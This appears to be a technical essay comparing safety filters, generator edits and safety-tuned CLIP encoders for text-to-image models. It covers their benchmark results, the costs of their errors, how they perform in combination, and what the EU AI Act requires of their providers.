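Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) reports much lower scores on UnsafeBench for both models, with an F1 of 0.58 for LlavaGuard and 0.53 for ShieldGemma 2. ShieldGemma 2 may score low partly because its training covers only three kinds of content, while UnsafeBench has eleven categories. OpenAI's GPT-4V was the best model in the original UnsafeBench test, with 0.709. The UnsafeBench annotators often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which limits how well any filter can do.

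Hateful images are especially difficult for filters to classify. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of them and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images in that category. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. Both filters missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

Changing a filter's rules is easier than getting the filter to apply them correctly. SingGuard accepts new rules at run time and names the rule that a picture breaks, so an operator can tell the user why the picture was blocked. But under changed rules, SingGuard made the right decision in only 74.2% of cases, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

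Four of the five conventional filters in UnsafeBench use CLIP's image encoder, so an operator who adopts a safer encoder should keep using the original for filtering.

### Changing the generator instead

Other methods make the image generator itself safer. Each applies to a single generator, so it isn't a shared fix, and it doesn't check the finished picture as a filter would.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) works while the generator is drawing. Stable Diffusion normally makes two noise predictions at each step, one for the prompt $p$ and one for an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between them. SLD adds a third prediction for a text $S$ that lists unsafe concepts:

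$$\epsilon_{\text{SLD}}=\epsilon(\varnothing)+s\Big[\epsilon(p)-\epsilon(\varnothing)-\mu\big(\epsilon(S)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

The number $s$ controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, and $\mu$ controls how strongly SLD steers away from the unsafe concepts. SLD sets $\mu$ to zero in the parts of the picture where the prompt isn't leading towards those concepts. Its weak, medium and strong versions differ in how easily the steering is triggered and how strong it is. The extra prediction makes every picture slower to generate.

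SafetyDPO retrains the generator on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures to make it more likely to produce safe ones. This adds no computation at run time.

Poppi and colleagues compared both methods with ShieldCLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table shows the percentage of harmful pictures:

| Method | What it changes | I2P, judged by NudeNet and Q16 | I2P, judged by LlavaGuard | MMA-Diffusion prompts, judged by NudeNet and Q16 |
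|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 38.1 | 24.8 | 41.7 |
| SLD-Strong | drawing process | 11.8 | 7.4 | 24.0 |
| SafetyDPO | generator's weights | 11.4 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| ShieldCLIP | text encoder | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

ShieldCLIP left about a third as many harmful I2P pictures as the other two methods when the first pair of judges scored them, and an even smaller fraction when LlavaGuard did. SLD-Strong was far weaker on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which are designed to get past safety measures. In Stable Diffusion XL, ShieldCLIP's lead over SafetyDPO was smaller, with 4.6% of I2P pictures judged harmful against 8.7% for SafetyDPO.

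Some methods that edit the generator did much worse. ESD lowered the I2P rate in Stable Diffusion v1.4 only to 37.0%, and UCE raised the rate in Stable Diffusion XL from 33.6% to 38.8%.

These results favour changing the encoder when a generator uses CLIP. But SLD and SafetyDPO don't require a matching pair of image and text encoders, so developers could in principle apply them to newer generators that use a language model as their text encoder.

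### How do true filters compare?

Poppi and colleagues' main comparison includes no output filter, and their usual scoring method could not have tested one fairly. The method uses NudeNet and Q16 to identify harmful pictures, so a filter built from the same two classifiers would block every picture that the method counts as harmful. The harmful rate would be 0%, however many unsafe pictures both classifiers had missed. The pair's F1 was only 0.665 on the UnsafeBench categories it covers. A fair test needs human judges or an independent classifier, and it has to count the harmless pictures that the filter blocks.

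The closest published test is *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024), which built an output filter from CLIP and compared it with seven ways of retraining a generator. Stable Diffusion's checker measures only how close a picture is to an unsafe concept. Espresso's filter also measures how close it is to an acceptable opposite, such as "peaceful" for "violence" or "clean" for "nudity". If the picture is closer to the unsafe concept, the filter replaces it with another picture. Das and colleagues also fine-tuned the filter's copy of CLIP to move acceptable and unacceptable concepts further apart, whereas redirection moves them closer together.

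A separate CLIP model scored how strongly the final pictures showed the unwanted concept. On I2P prompts about nudity, Espresso scored 0.15, and the best retrained generator scored 0.57. On violence, the scores were 0.20 and 0.55. The comparison favors Espresso, because both Espresso and the scoring model use versions of CLIP and may miss the same unwanted content. None of the seven retrained generators had a changed text encoder.

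The researchers also compared Espresso with Unsafe Diffusion, an earlier filter that trains a small neural network on CLIP's embeddings:

| Type of content | Espresso, unsafe pictures missed | Espresso, harmless pictures blocked | Unsafe Diffusion, unsafe pictures missed | Unsafe Diffusion, harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nudity | 14% | 1% | 39% | 1% |
| violence | 20% | 8% | 90% | 1% |
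| disturbing | 53% | 1% | 89% | 1% |
| hateful | 42% | 6% | 100% | 1% |

The researchers may have counted every picture from the I2P prompts as unsafe, which would make the miss rates too high, because many of these prompts produce harmless pictures that a filter should let through. The false-alarm rates come from only 200 everyday prompts, so one percentage point is two pictures. An operator who ran all four of Espresso's checks would block between 8% and 16% of harmless pictures, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

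ShieldCLIP and Espresso can't be ranked from these results, because the judges and the ways of counting differ too much. On I2P, ShieldCLIP leaves about 9% of the original number of harmful pictures, which is lower than any of Espresso's miss rates. No published test seems to compare a safer encoder with an output filter using the same prompts and an independent judge. Such a test would also need harmless prompts, to compare the pictures that the filter blocks with those that the changed encoder gets wrong.

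### Do several safeguards work better together?

A developer can use more than one method. If two safeguards fail independently, using both should leave very little harmful content. Yousaf and colleagues combined SafeR-CLIP with SLD and with a negative prompt, which is text listing what the generator should leave out.

On I2P, SafeR-CLIP alone lowered the harmful rate from 37.1% to 16.0%, so 43% of the harmful pictures remained. If it were equally effective on the pictures that another safeguard misses, the combined rate would be

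$$r_{\text{both}}=r_{\text{other}}\times\frac{16.0}{37.1}$$

The same calculation works for the ViSU prompts, where SafeR-CLIP lowered the rate from 23.9% to 4.3%.

| Other safeguard | I2P, alone | I2P, expected with SafeR-CLIP | I2P, measured | ViSU, alone | ViSU, expected with SafeR-CLIP | ViSU, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Weak | 23.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| SLD-Medium | 17.4% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
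| SLD-Strong | 12.1% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| negative prompt | 12.3% | 5.3% | 11.9% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Every combination did worse than it would have if the methods' effects were independent. On I2P, adding SafeR-CLIP to SLD-Strong barely helped. It helped more with the weaker versions of SLD, but all four combinations ended up between 11.9% and 13.9%.

One explanation is that the safeguards fail on the same prompts. For example, a prompt that never names anything unsafe contains little for either the encoder or SLD to respond to.

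Overlap alone can't explain these results, however. Apart from chance, two safeguards that merely overlapped would never do worse together than one of them alone, yet some categories got worse. With SafeR-CLIP added to SLD-Strong, the rate rose from 8.4% to 10.8% for illegal acts, from 11.2% to 13.0% for self-harm and from 18.5% to 19.5% for shocking content. It fell from 4.2% to 1.7% for sexual content and from 18.6% to 15.6% for violence.

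The two approaches may also interfere with each other. This seemed to happen with Safe-CLIP and SLD in Stable Diffusion 2.0, because a redirected encoder gives SLD's list of unsafe concepts a more harmless embedding. A developer might avoid the problem by encoding the list once with the original CLIP and storing the result, but Yousaf and colleagues did not test this.

The judges' false alarms could also keep the measured rates above zero even if a safeguard removed every harmful image. These false alarms probably don't explain most of the remaining 12%, because ShieldCLIP reached 3.5% on the same prompts with a similar pair of judges.

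An output filter should work better with a safer encoder than SLD does, because it checks the finished image and can use its own copy of CLIP, so the safety change can't disable it. The filter and the encoder may still miss some of the same cases. If the changed encoder removes the obvious cases and leaves the subtle ones, the filter will miss a larger share of what remains than its usual miss rate suggests.

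### What do the mistakes cost?

Unsafe requests are rare in many applications, so a safety measure's effect on harmless requests can matter more than its effect on unsafe ones. Suppose an image generator receives a million requests, and one in a thousand is unsafe. A filter blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 15% of unsafe ones. A changed encoder lets 10% of unsafe requests succeed and noticeably spoils 2% of harmless ones, for instance by leaving out an object the user asked for. These numbers are invented but plausible given the tests above.

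| Result | Filter | Changed encoder |
|---|---|---|
| harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 0 |
| harmless requests altered | 0 | 999,000 |
| altered requests that are noticeably worse | 0 | 19,980 |
| unsafe requests that succeed | 150 | 100 |

The filter blocks 10,840 requests, and 92% of them are harmless. A moderator who took 30 seconds to review each one would need about 90 hours. The changed encoder creates no such queue, but nobody has a list of the 19,980 pictures it spoils, which are mixed in with 979,020 good ones.

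To compare the two, let $H$ be the harm from one unsafe picture, measured in spoiled or blocked harmless requests. The total costs are

$$C_{\text{filter}}=9{,}990+150H\qquad C_{\text{encoder}}=19{,}980+100H$$

Changing the encoder is better if $H$ is above 200, meaning that one unsafe picture does more harm than 200 spoiled requests. The operator of a children's website might well think it does, but the operator of a tool for adult artists might not.

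The answer depends on the share of unsafe requests and on how much each method damages harmless ones. If one request in ten were unsafe, changing the encoder would be better whenever $H$ exceeded 1.8. In the original example, if the changed encoder spoiled 5% of harmless requests, $H$ would have to exceed about 800 for it to be better than the filter. If the filter instead blocked 8% of harmless requests, as Espresso's violence check did, changing the encoder would be better at any value of $H$.

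The share of harmless requests that are spoiled is the hardest number to find. The TIFA test gives some idea for image generation. Its share of correct answers was 4.7 percentage points lower with DES than with the original model, and 0.9 points lower with SAGE. Each prompt has about six questions, so the share of pictures with at least one new error could be higher than the drop in the score. An operator can measure the share of spoiled requests by giving the old and new systems the same harmless requests and asking people to compare the results.

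Blocking a request may also be better or worse for the user than returning a degraded result. A user whose request is blocked gets nothing but knows it and can rephrase, while a slightly wrong picture may still be useful. In search or captioning, though, a user may never learn that a result is missing or a description is false.

Filters also cost money to run. In the UnsafeBench test, GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images. At that rate, a million images would cost $20,000 and take 35 days if checked one at a time. A small classifier on top of CLIP is far cheaper, especially if the application has already computed the embedding. Operators can also use a cheap filter for most images and send only the doubtful ones to a larger model. SingGuard has a mode like this, which answers quickly when its confidence is high and otherwise reasons through the rules.

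### Who decides, and who has to be told?

A filter lets each operator decide what to block and explain the decision to its own users, whereas a small group of researchers decides for everyone who adopts a changed encoder. ShieldCLIP's 28 categories, for example, include vulgar humour and mental health issues. A developer who wants protection only from pornography can't adopt just that part of the change, and the developer's users have even less say.

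Downstream developers therefore need to know which categories the encoder redirects, how much accuracy it loses on different subjects, and which thresholds or detectors they have to recheck. European law probably doesn't require anyone to give them this information.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. CLIP seems to fit this definition, but the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a narrower indicative test, under which a model normally counts if its training used more than $10^{23}$ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

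CLIP meets neither part of the test. It produces only embeddings, and OpenAI trained its largest Vision Transformer version on 256 graphics cards for 12 days, or at most about $3\times10^{22}$ operations. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide otherwise in a particular case. Chatbot models that serve as text encoders, such as Qwen2.5-VL, can generate text, so the Act is much more likely to cover them.

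The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. It exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose a systemic risk. Even if CLIP counted as a general-purpose model, the exemption might cover a safety-tuned copy released under such a licence.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Safety fine-tuning uses far less. ShieldCLIP's training makes at most 50 passes through 179,000 quadruplets, or about 18 million image-caption pairs. That is about 0.14% of the 12.8 billion pairs OpenAI processed when it trained CLIP, in 32 passes through 400 million pairs.

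The Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and education. Providers of these systems must agree in writing with their component suppliers on the information and technical help the providers need. Free and open-source components are again exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. In practice, a company that puts a safety-tuned CLIP into a hiring tool would remain responsible for the tool and have to find out for itself what the encoder no longer recognises.

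Researchers can voluntarily fill much of this gap with little effort by publishing accuracy for each subject instead of a single average, and by releasing the changed encoder under a new name. If they replaced the original file instead, applications that automatically download the latest version would behave differently without their developers having chosen the change.
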